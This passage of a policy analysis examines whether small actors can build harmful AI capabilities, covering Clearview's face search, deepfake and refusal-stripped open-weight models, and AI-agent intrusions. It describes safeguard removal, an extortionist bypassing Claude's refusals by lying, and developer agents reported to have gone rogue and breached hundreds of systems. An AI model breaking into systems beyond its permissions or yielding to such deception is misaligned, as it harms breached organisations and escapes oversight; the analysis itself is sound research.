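The lists take little space to store. If each list has 512 numbers and each number takes four bytes, one face takes 2,048 bytes. Three billion faces then take about 6 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Copies of the photographs would take far more room, but a search needs only the lists and the addresses.

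The computing is modest too. Suppose a network uses 25 billion operations to process one face. Training takes about three times as many operations per picture as running the network, for the same reason as in language models. Training with 20 passes through 10 million pictures then takes about 1.5 × 10^19 operations, less than 1/600,000 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Running the network once over three billion scraped faces takes another 7.5 × 10^19. A single A100 would do both jobs in a little over three days at its full rated speed, or about three weeks at 15% of that speed.

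Searching quickly is harder. Comparing one face with three billion others takes only about 3 trillion operations, which an A100 at full speed can do in a hundredth of a second, but the machine has to read all 6 terabytes of data. In Biometric Update's *How Clearview developed its method for fast search*, Terence Liu, Clearview's head of machine learning, said that keeping the whole database in working memory costs too much and reading it from disc is slow. He said search was manageable with 300 million images but became a research problem above a billion.

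Clearview sorted the lists into "buckets" of similar faces. A small index in working memory picks the most promising buckets for each search, and the system reads only those from disc. Clearview claims that this cut its computing costs by 80% and let it handle ten times as many searches. Liu also credited the open-source libraries he built on. A small team could therefore build a fast search of billions of faces, but an amateur with a downloaded algorithm would still have to solve this problem first.

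All image counts in the table are Clearview's own. The company advertised "millions" of photos in 2018 and over a billion faces in 2019. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported Ton-That's October 2021 figure of 10 billion. The latest figure is from Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*. The storage column assumes one face per image and 2,048 bytes per face.

| Date | Images in Clearview's database | Storage for the lists of numbers | Reported by |
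|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | more than 3 billion | 6 terabytes | BuzzFeed News |
| October 2021 | more than 10 billion | 20 terabytes | IAPP |
| March 2022 | more than 20 billion | 41 terabytes | Biometric Update |
| 2023 | about 30 billion | 61 terabytes | Gizmodo |
| November 2023 | 40 billion | 82 terabytes | Biometric Update |
| June 2024 | 50 billion | 102 terabytes | Biometric Update |
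| February 2026 | more than 60 billion | 123 terabytes | ID Tech Wire |
| September 2026 | more than 70 billion | 143 terabytes | Biometric Update |

These figures are numbers of images, and one person can appear in many of them. When Ton-That searched for Hill's face, the app found about 160 different photos of her. Growth did not make the system more expensive to run, at least for a while. Ton-That told Biometric Update that storing and searching 40 billion images cost 36% less than 30 billion had, so the cost per image had roughly halved.

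### Accuracy among billions of faces

A larger database is more likely to contain the right person, but it also contains more people who look like that person. The expected number of wrong faces in a search is the number of stored faces multiplied by the false-match rate, which is the chance that the system accepts a picture of someone else as a match. At an illustrative rate of one in a billion, a search of 10 billion stored faces returns about 10^10 × 10^-9 = 10 wrong faces, and a search of 70 billion returns about 70. The operator can require a closer match, but the system will then miss more pictures of the right person.

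This arithmetic makes Clearview's early advertising hard to interpret. In material for the Atlanta police, Clearview claimed a correct match 98.6% of the time in a test with a million faces, against 83.3% for the Chinese company Tencent and 70.4% for Google. The benchmark's organisers told BuzzFeed News that they had not validated the figure. Even if it was right, a test with a million faces doesn't show how well the system works on a much larger database. At one false match per billion comparisons, searching a million faces returns a wrong face about once in a thousand searches, while searching three billion returns about three wrong faces per search.

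Clearview sent its algorithm to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency that tests face recognition, but by Hill's account only years after police had begun using the app on real cases. Biometric Update reported that in early 2022 the company was citing its NIST results as proof that the technology was powerful and reliable. An outside test is better evidence than a flyer, but a test of the algorithm doesn't cover the scraped database behind it or the officer who decides what to do with a match.

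Both kinds of error have occurred in practice. One early tester told BuzzFeed News that he had searched for his own photos and got no matches. In 2019 an email alert to police described a man from an Argentine LinkedIn page as a "possible match" for the suspect in a Brooklyn assault, but the man who had turned himself in had a different name. Randall Reed of Atlanta spent a week in jail over thefts in Louisiana, where he had never been, after police there relied on a Clearview match.

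Errors matter much less to a stalker than to police, so a face search engine can be too unreliable for an arrest and still good enough to identify a stranger. A stalker who photographs someone on a train can look through ten candidates and often rule out nine by age, city or a familiar coat.

### Public search engines and home-made versions

Clearview now restricts its face database to police and other government users, but other services are open to anyone. PimEyes, a website run by a start-up, lets users upload a picture of any face and find other pictures of it on the web. At one early count it had data on more than 900 million faces, less than a third of Clearview's total in January 2020. Its makers present it as a way for people to monitor their own online presence. Michigan Public (2023) reported criticism that stalkers could use it and that it had collected countless images of children.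 It also found that some results showed the wrong person. When Hill searched for her daughter, then five, PimEyes found a photo that Hill had forgotten was online. The company removed the result when she asked.

AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters* quoted an investigator who knew of only two other public tools, FindClone and Search4faces. Both cover VKontakte, a Russian social network. On an anonymous Russian forum, FindClone subscribers offered their unused searches to strangers, which extended access beyond paying customers. The strangers replied with pictures of people they wanted found.

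Two Swiss journalists, Timo Grossenbacher and Felix Michel, tested how easily someone could build a face search engine. They downloaded 230,000 public Instagram images and used free software to compare them with the official portraits of candidates in the 2019 federal elections. The software identified hundreds of politicians, according to Swiss Press Award's *It's that easy to build a surveillance machine* (2021). Hill took the experiment as proof that Clearview would be easy to copy even if regulators shut the company down.

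The experiment supports that only in part. Its collection was about 13,000 times smaller than Clearview's in January 2020, so the lists of numbers would fit in half a gigabyte and the search problem that Liu described would not arise. The journalists also looked for a known group of people whose portraits they already had. They did show that the recognition step is available to anyone. That is enough for many harmful purposes, because someone who wants to identify the members of one protest group or one profession doesn't need billions of pictures. Madison Square Garden, the New York events venue, took lawyers' photos from their firms' websites and used them to turn away anyone from about 90 firms that had sued it. It is a large business, but anyone could have collected those photos.

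In 2024 two Harvard students identified strangers on a train without building a search engine. They wore smart glasses with a camera, and a phone showed them the strangers' names, home addresses and family members before the next stop. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026) describes the system as a chain of three existing parts, each legal on its own: the camera, face-matching software and the websites of data brokers, which sell personal details. CaraComp itself sells face recognition, and a demonstration doesn't show how often the chain fails. But the students' own contribution was to connect other people's existing services, so their costs are a poor measure of what it took to create the capability.

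### From a face to a file on a person

Clearview has since been working to automate the steps that follow a face match. In September 2026 WIRED revealed a prototype, InquiryIQ, based on files that Clearview's login page sent to visitors' browsers before they signed in. Antipov (2026), in *Оруэлл о таком даже не подозревал*, describes how it is meant to work. An investigator runs an ordinary face search, selects the details that look right, and can add age, sex, race, and hair and eye colour. The program then searches the web by itself, opens pages and runs face recognition on the pictures it finds. It assembles the results into a "Candidate Graph" of possible identities and connections, with likely addresses, phone numbers, employers, aliases, arrests and associates.

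Investigators could already do all of this by hand, but Antipov thinks the system could cut the time from days or weeks to minutes. The leaked files cover only the interface, so they can't be used to check how well the system performs. The system displays warnings that accounts and arrest records may be wrong, and officers must confirm that they have verified a finding before adding it to a profile. Clearview says it is still testing InquiryIQ and has not released it to police, according to Lacsina in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*.

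Unlike the original app, InquiryIQ depends on language models from large developers. The prototype offered a choice of models from xAI and from Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models. Clearview said its developers were comparing them internally. As long as a tool like this runs on a rented model, a regulator of large developers has some influence over automated research on people, which it never had over face search.

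### Did large companies choose not to build it?

Hill describes Clearview's achievement as "ethical arbitrage", meaning that the founders were willing to do what companies with the same ability thought wrong. She has good evidence for this. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said that face search was the one technology Google had built and decided to hold back, because of what a dictator could do with it. Facebook had a version as well. Hill watched a video in which its engineers fixed a smartphone to the brim of a baseball cap, and the phone called out the name of whoever the wearer looked at. Hill recounts in *A secretive startup's quest to end privacy through facial recognition* that both companies also bought small start-ups working on the same thing, which kept the capability off the market for longer.

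This history supports the first claim about scale reasonably well. Large companies had face search at least five years before Clearview, so an authority that had asked Google and Facebook what they were holding back could have had years of warning.

However, if restraint had been the only barrier, a newcomer without scruples could have built Clearview in 2011. Hill's account suggests why that would have been difficult. Face recognition improved greatly between 2007 and 2017, partly because users of Facebook and other sites uploaded huge numbers of pictures and often tagged the people in them, which gave researchers thousands of labelled photographs of the same person. The better algorithms then became free to download. Cost and lack of knowledge probably kept most small teams out in 2011, but by 2017 the only remaining barrier was restraint, which a newcomer could ignore. The start-ups that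 Google and Facebook bought complicate this explanation, because some small teams were evidently making progress earlier, but Hill does not describe how far they had got.

The large companies also held back partly out of self-interest. Facebook thought such a product might be illegal, and it later paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over a much milder feature, which suggested the names of friends in users' photos. A start-up with $1.4 million has far less to lose. This kind of restraint is stronger in companies that governments already watch than in new ones, so it can't substitute for rules that cover small developers.

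The best argument that scale still mattered is the photographs that platforms had already gathered. When Hill searched for her own face, PimEyes found many photos of her, but Clearview found more because it had scraped more sites, including social media. A rival with equally good software would still need a comparable collection.

The platforms' best chance of keeping the pictures from Clearview was to make scraping harder, and Hill thinks Facebook could have done more. After her first article, several platforms sent Clearview letters demanding that it stop scraping and delete the pictures. As far as she knew in 2023, none had sued and Clearview had deleted nothing. Face search thus required data on a large scale, which the platforms had already gathered, but almost no large-scale computing. A small team can repeat the method wherever a large body of useful material is already public, but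 not for a capability whose essential data nobody has published.

### The attempts that left no record

These cases don't show how often small teams succeed. Clearview itself came close to disappearing. Smartcheckr failed as a political research business, a start-up accelerator decided the company was not a good fit, and at least one investor turned it down on ethical grounds. If the founders had given up in 2018, hardly anyone would know they had tried.

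The sample is also unrepresentative because Clearview came to light through police records. A researcher who was asking police forces for their records on face recognition received a 26-page file from Atlanta and passed the tip to Hill. A team that sold only to private clients, or used its tool only for itself, would not appear in such records. The known cases may therefore leave out successful teams as well as failed ones.

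In 2023 Michigan Public expected copies of PimEyes to proliferate, but these reports include only a few public face search engines. Building a good one may be harder than Hill believes. It is equally possible that fear of the law, or the difficulty of making money from it, has put most people off.

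## Counts and downloads: what people build from released image and text models

The face search cases do not show how many other people tried. Modified AI models are easier to count, because many of the people who make them upload them to public websites. Most of these people are small actors modifying a model that a company or university has published.

DeepNude, an early example, was an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. An anonymous programmer built it by adapting pix2pix, which researchers had made freely available. The programmer released the app in June 2019 and withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but Puri reports that clones still exist and contribute to sexual extortion.

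### Image models made to depict real people

The most careful count of DeepNude's successors is *Deepfakes on Demand*, from the Oxford Internet Institute (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). The researchers collected every model on a popular website for sharing image models that its maker had tagged as depicting a celebrity. They found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total since the site opened in November 2022, an average of about 430 each. Nearly all were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people, and most were named after the person they depicted. Their makers had usually fine-tuned a published image model to produce that person's likeness.

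To find out whom the models targeted, the researchers took 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from the same site and from Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. From the names and descriptions, they judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person. Of those, 96% targeted women. Not all the targets were famous. More than 1,000 models in the larger collection had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

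It is harder to tell how many of the models people use to make sexual pictures. In the larger collection, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% the tag "nude". But the site prohibits sexual depictions of real people, so makers have a reason to hide that purpose, and for ethical reasons Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures. The true share could be far higher than the tagged share, though the count must also include models that people use for harmless portraits.

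Making such a model took as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. These figures come from makers' descriptions and online tutorials, and the 15 minutes from a video advertising the speed of the process, so they are probably close to the best case. Some of the most popular models used about 200 photographs. Even if the work took ten times as long, a hobbyist could finish it in an evening.

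The makers seem to have earned very little from the site. User tips for all the celebrity models came to roughly $1,500, or about four cents a model. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded such a model, half had shared only one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Rules aimed at businesses would miss most of these people, but the website can do a good deal to stop harmful uploads. It publicly reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery, and the researchers found no model there for making realistic pictures of children.

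### Abuse imagery and fake nudes

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse imagery online and works to have it removed, identified 6,310 AI-made still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). Video has grown much faster, from 13 AI-made videos in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

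The trend is less steady than these figures suggest. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 AI-made images and videos for 2025, only 14% more than in 2024. That implies about 7,000 still images in 2024, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third in 2025 before rising again. The fall may reflect a change in what the public reported or where analysts looked, since counts like this depend partly on both, but the growth in video is too large to explain that way.

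AI-made imagery is still a small part of the IWF's work. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery in 2025. Its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) puts the number containing realistic AI material at 491, or fewer than two in a thousand, up from 193 in 2024.

None of these totals shows which model an offender used. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes many of the pictures as the work of people with powerful hardware and methods that can take months to master, so the totals don't mean that anyone with a laptop can make the worst of this material. A single determined person can still do it, so the barrier is skill and time, which a compute threshold doesn't measure.

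"Nudify" services remove even that barrier. A customer uploads a photograph and receives a fake nude, without owning or understanding a model. The services don't publish their sales, and web traffic gives only a rough idea of demand for sexual deepfakes in general. Hawkins and colleagues cite up to 17 million hits a month for one popular deepfake pornography site, but hits include repeat visits, and people who watch such material may never make any.

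Reports from victims measure harm more directly than download counts do. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these images may have been made with ordinary photo editing, and many children who find such a picture will not report it. Lawmakers and victims have begun to take action against the services.

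### Text models that no longer refuse

GPT-4chan was the text counterpart of DeepNude. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made it in 2022 by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters. He trained it on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist abuse, and let it post thousands of messages on the board before revealing what he had done. Hugging Face blocked further downloads of GPT-4chan, but GPT-J remained available. Criminals have since reportedly used GPT-J to run chatbots that they sold on underground forums.

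Kilcher taught a model to write hateful text, but most people who now modify text models for harmful use want to keep the model's abilities and remove its refusals. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and undoing that training in an open-weight model is cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that did it to a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

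Three studies have counted the results on Hugging Face. The table sets them beside the Oxford count.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Number | Recorded downloads | Data up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Image models tagged as depicting a celebrity, on one website | 34,439 | 14.9 million | December 2024 |
| Lin and colleagues | Text models without effective refusals, including some that never had them | 11,598 | about 179 million | July 2025 |
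| Sokhansanj | Text models whose labels suggest that someone weakened their refusals | 8,608 | 43.1 million | September 2025 |
| 10a Labs | Text models with refusals removed, originals only | 3,471 | not given | March 2026 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 | not given | March 2026 |

The largest download figure, 179 million, is the most misleading. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started from models openly labelled as uncensored and used a program to find others with related ancestry or training data. But seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are original releases from Mistral AI and EleutherAI, and those seven account for about 73 million of the downloads. They came with weak safeguards or none, so nobody had to remove anything, and most people who downloaded them probably wanted an ordinary small model.

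The security company 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) explains much of the remaining difference by separating originals from copies. Other users make an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original so that it will run on ordinary computers. Counting every copy as a model therefore exaggerates how many people are removing refusals. The copies do make the models harder to withdraw, because they remain available after the original is deleted. An AI model sorted the entries for 10a Labs, and nobody checked its decisions by hand, so even the lower figure is approximate.

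Modified models comply with unsafe requests more often than unmodified ones. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. Lin and colleagues tested a different sample with different requests and found rates of 69% and 23%. The similar results are good evidence that the labels are mostly accurate. However, neither test measured whether the answers would have worked, and a model that agrees to help with a crime may still give useless advice.

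Most of the makers seem to be individuals or small teams. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had produced an original, and 61% of them had produced only one. Until late 2025, makers needed to understand how a language model works inside, though the work already took little computing power. Then someone published a free program that automated the work and removed the need for that knowledge, and output rose from about 89 new originals a month to about 338.

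How people use the models is much less certain. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended one, and classed a quarter as openly malicious, or built for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The applications averaged about seven "stars", which users give to projects they like, so most probably had a tiny audience. By contrast, Lin and colleagues mention a commercial service with a reported 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

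Download counts are a poor substitute for this missing information. Hugging Face doesn't publish figures for individual users, and someone who runs a model on a new rented machine each day may download it each time, which inflates the totals. But one downloaded image model can produce any number of pictures, and outsiders can't count models that people share privately or keep to themselves. Developers also can't see what people ask a model that runs on the user's own computer. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack on a building in the United States. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the model told him anything he couldn't have found elsewhere.

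### What the modifiers did not have to pay for

Nobody in these counts could have built a model from scratch. Twenty photographs are enough to add one woman's face to an image model, but not to teach it what bodies, clothes and daylight look like. Training a text model with 70 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens takes about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That costs about $530,000 in chip rental at Heim and Koessler's price and up to $4 million on Denain and Wu's assumptions, before wages and failed experiments. Removing the refusals from a model of that size can cost $200, less than 1/2,600 of the lower figure.

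A few companies supplied most of the models that people modified. According to 10a Labs, models from Meta, Google, Mistral AI and Alibaba underlie roughly three-quarters of the modified text models. People also turn to new models as they are released. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux was released, and by that December 44% of the small add-ons for Flux on the site depicted identifiable people. The Chinese share of new uncensored text models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, which 10a Labs attributes to the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models. Easier fine-tuning also contributed, at least for Flux, but people still needed the model's weights to fine-tune it.

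The release of the weights was therefore the decisive act, because authorities that once had one company to deal with now face more than a thousand accounts and an unknown number of private users. Hugging Face has since removed one account with 936 compressed copies, but 10a Labs found that other copies of those models remain elsewhere. Developers can attach conditions to a release, but often do not. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found an acceptable-use policy for only 21.2% of the 500 most downloaded open models. They doubt that courts would enforce many of those policies, and developers usually cannot tell when somebody has broken one.

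This counts heavily against the assumption that a modification using little compute can't add much danger, which underlies the European Commission's cutoff of one third of the original compute. The assumption fails for a different reason with each kind of modification. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so the harm the modified model can do is limited by what its developer put into it, and a regulator would have seen most of the danger by testing the original with its safeguards off. Fine-tuning on photographs adds the likeness of a particular person, and no test of the original could have identified the victim.

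Some released models don't need their safeguards removed. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in dual-use biology, which could serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

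CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which suggests it blocked some. SaferAI's result of zero may therefore depend on the tasks it chose. The difference matters less than it would for a closed model, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards however strong they are. Better refusals in GLM-5.2 would have stopped casual users but hardly hindered a determined attacker.

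### The case for releasing weights

The harmful variants are a small part of what people do with open models. Hugging Face held more than two million models of all kinds when Sokhansanj counted 8,608 with weakened refusals, or about 0.4%. The 8,608 models had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary Qwen model. In the Oxford sample, 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants depicted identifiable people. The Flux share is high enough that a developer releasing a similar image model today has good reason to expect this misuse.

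Open weights let outside researchers examine a model, repeat each other's experiments and adapt it to uses its developer never considered. Organisations can also run the model on their own machines without sending private records to a supplier. Open weights also help people defend against hacking. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model the security firm Graphistry had tested that it found good enough to recommend for demanding cybersecurity work. Hugging Face used the same model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more.

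Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates this, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His objection is to releasing dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't apply to most open models. It is strongest when defenders need months of repairs to counter a capability, and weak when they can use the capability as quickly as attackers can.

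Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. It had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities, and in August 2026 it gave access only to selected security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay in releasing the weights to the risk of cyberattacks. The delay gives the partners time to repair their software before attackers have the model. It does little for small hospitals or charities outside this group, unless a partner also repairs the software they use.

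## Incident reports: small crews and lone attackers using AI to break into networks

By the time Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, attackers had been using AI models to break into networks for at least a year. At first they mostly used AI for single steps, such as writing a fraudulent email. In the newer cases they used an AI agent, a program that lets a model carry out long tasks by running commands and reacting to the results. If an agent can do the work of a hacking crew, one person may be able to do damage that used to take a team. Investigators have described five such intrusions since August 2025 in enough detail to compare.

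### A lone extortionist with a rented model

The first is in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The attacker stole data and threatened to publish it, using Claude at every stage, including to work out from the victims' finances how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid.

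If all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a hundredth of the $1 billion in damage that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic. Ransom is only part of the cost of a break-in, and the harm from stolen medical records is hard to measure in dollars. Even so, extortion of this size is a matter for ordinary criminal law and falls well below the harms the frontier laws were written to prevent.

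It is less clear how skilled the attacker was. Anthropic wrote in its summary that people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware, which would once have taken years of training. But Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said of the extortion case that a sophisticated person could now do alone what might have taken a team of sophisticated people, in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. The details fit Klein's account better, because the attacker gave Claude written instructions on which methods to prefer, and a beginner is unlikely to have had preferences. The difference matters for policy because if AI multiplies the work of skilled criminals, the same sort of people will carry out more attacks, whereas if it replaces skill, far more people could become attackers.

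### The attack on Taiwan's government

On August 12, 2026, the Israeli security company Dream announced that a team of AI agents had spent four days stealing data from an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the agents obtained scores of officials' passwords, took personnel records from the justice ministry and scanned the nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counts 85 compromised accounts and more than 2,564 stolen personnel records, across 21 connected systems that the agents had mapped. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the attackers used two open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, and ran up to eight agents at once.

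The words "fully autonomous" in that title overstate the evidence. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack in July, but described it as a mixture of manual work and AI agents. The security company Tenable presents Dream's figures as if the ministry had confirmed them, but the ministry statement that Blanchard and Satter quote contains none of them. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. TechRadar's *World first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* notes that Dream published no confirmation from victims, and that Dream's summary and detailed account differ on whether the attackers succeeded in installing backdoors. There is good evidence that AI agents took part in the attack, but much less to show how little the humans did. Cris Thomas, of the code security company Semgrep, told Reuters that "a capable operator" was in charge, since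 somebody had to choose the target and set the objective.

It is also unclear whether the attackers were a small group. The operators wrote their own messages in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland, and their targets matched what Chinese intelligence has sought from Taiwan before. Tenable thinks the most likely culprit is a contractor close to the state or a patriotic hacker, with the state itself a close second, but all of this rests on Dream's analysis. The case therefore doesn't prove that a small actor broke into a government, but it does suggest that one could have afforded to. The agent programs were free, and apart from the agents, Tenable found nothing in the attackers' methods or equipment beyond what ordinary criminals use.

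The campaign was also small by Taiwan's standards. Its National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025, though a count that large must be mostly automated probes.

### Three less-documented cases

On July 30, 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking operator probably working from the city of Zhuhai. According to Tenable, the operator connected the Hermes agent to a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and had it search for vulnerable systems automatically. Working by hand, the operator also stole data from three targets and gained the ability to run commands on 11 other systems. Tenable concludes that the barrier to this kind of attack "is collapsing", but the case only partly supports that conclusion. One person built an automated attack tool from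 freely available parts, but the confirmed break-ins came from the person's own skill.

The evidence that an AI agent worked alone is stronger in the case of JADEPUFFER, an attacker who broke into software for building AI applications and went on to extort money over a database. When one step failed, the agent found the cause and issued a correction within 31 seconds, according to the security company Sysdig, and a person could hardly have done that so fast.

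In the fifth case, the security company Trend Micro found that a group it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040 had compromised six government entities in Mexico between December 27, 2025 and January 4, 2026. An AI agent supported the group from the first entry onwards, and in some cases the group stole the data it wanted.

| Case | Attackers | Model | Reported damage | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
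| Extortion, 2025 | One person, apparently skilled | Claude, rented | At least 17 organisations; demands of $75,000 to over $500,000 | Anthropic investigated its own service |
| Mexico, December 2025 to January 2026 | A group | An AI agent | Six government entities, with data stolen from some | Leaked conversations with the agent |
| JADEPUFFER, by July 2026 | Number unknown | An AI agent | Extortion over a database | Sysdig's investigation |
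| Zhuhai operator, July 2026 | One person, able to break in by hand | A DeepSeek model | Data from three targets, access to 11 other systems | The operator left the files exposed |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Number unknown, possible state ties | Not identified | 85 accounts, more than 2,564 personnel records | Dream recovered the attackers' files |

### States, and the developers' own agents

Companies often report state-backed users alongside criminals. Anthropic's report also covers a Chinese actor who used Claude at almost every stage of an attack, and North Korean workers who used it to get and keep remote programming jobs under false pretences. Their wages were meant to fund North Korea's weapons programmes. The workers seemed unable to do basic technical work without Claude, which is better evidence that AI can replace skill than anything in the extortion case. But a government organised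 the scheme, which involved many accounts. A state that loses access to a model can train or hire people instead, as North Korea did before it used AI, so a state's use of AI is weak evidence of what a small crew could do.

In 2026, AI agents belonging to four large developers (Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI) went rogue and broke into hundreds of systems run by companies and governments, according to *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). These breaches are the largest group of known AI break-ins that year, and no criminal was behind them. The five cases in the table affected well under a hundred organisations in total. The comparison is unfair in one way, because developers have disclosed many of their accidents and criminals don't disclose their crimes. The breaches are still a strong reason to keep watching the large developers, whatever small crews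 turn out to be capable of.

### Renting and owning

An attacker who rents access to a frontier model relies on a capability that took enormous resources to build, and the model's owner can withdraw that access. Anthropic banned the extortionist's accounts, started building a detector for that kind of activity and passed technical details to other organisations. It could do all this without knowing who the attacker was. But the extortionist had targeted at least 17 organisations before the ban, and a banned customer can try again under another name or with another supplier.

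Nobody can cut off an attacker who runs downloaded weights. Axios reported that Z.ai planned to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by only two weeks, and that it acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the model afterwards. Safeguards inside the model don't make up for this lack of control. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the US military academy at West Point, describes a pilot test of how readily leading models would help terrorists. Safeguards were generally poor, and open-weight models whose refusals someone had removed had almost none left. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight models, therefore recommends that developers release weights only if there is credible evidence that they can effectively reduce the risks.

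None of the five cases is a confirmed example of an attacker running downloaded weights. An open-source agent is only the program that directs a model, and the model can run on the attacker's computer or in a company's data centre. Press reports on Taiwan stressed that the tools were open source, but that doesn't show where the model ran, and Dream did not identify the model. DeepSeek publishes weights but also sells access to its models online, and the Zhuhai operator's exposed files included the kind of keys that customers use to call online services. Those keys may have been for something else, but they make it at least as likely that the operator paid for online access as that they ran downloaded weights.

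An attacker can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. The company can close the account, but other hosts can offer the same model, so the attacker loses only a few hours. With a closed model such as Claude, a ban by the developer at least forces the attacker to switch to a different model, which may be worse.

The safeguards developers put on rented models can also hinder defenders. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the OpenAI break-in after safeguards on American frontier models had stopped those models from helping. The extortionist, however, got past Claude's safeguards by lying about the purpose of the work. A developer who tightens safeguards to stop more attackers will also turn away more people trying to repair the damage.

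### From break-ins to terrorism

These intruders wanted money or information. In October 2026, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center considered attackers who want to kill. Their paper, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, assumes that such an attack will happen and asks which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have made it possible. It defines a major event as terrorism that meets SB 53's test of catastrophic harm, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

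Stephen Casper told Pazzanese that the attack would probably involve either a closed frontier model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. This forecast rules out little besides closed models with good safeguards, and it doesn't settle whether terrorists are more likely to use a hosted model or download one. But it does bear on the assumption about scale, because in both cases a developer would have made the decisive choice before any terrorist was involved, either by offering a poorly protected service or by publishing the weights. Most developers of highly capable models are large. If this one is too, a government that watches large developers is watching the right people, provided it looks at what they release as well as what they train.

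"Poor safeguards" may describe most of the market. In a later article, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Antonia Juelich (2026), another author of the study, reports that the US Government Accountability Office tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that all four produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. Carrying out an attack takes much more than a plan that looks viable to an auditor, and the result doesn't show how much the chatbots added to what a search engine would have found. Juelich also draws on her interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who told her that they had begun using AI years earlier. Boko Haram is much too large to be a small actor, but it used AI without having a computing cluster.

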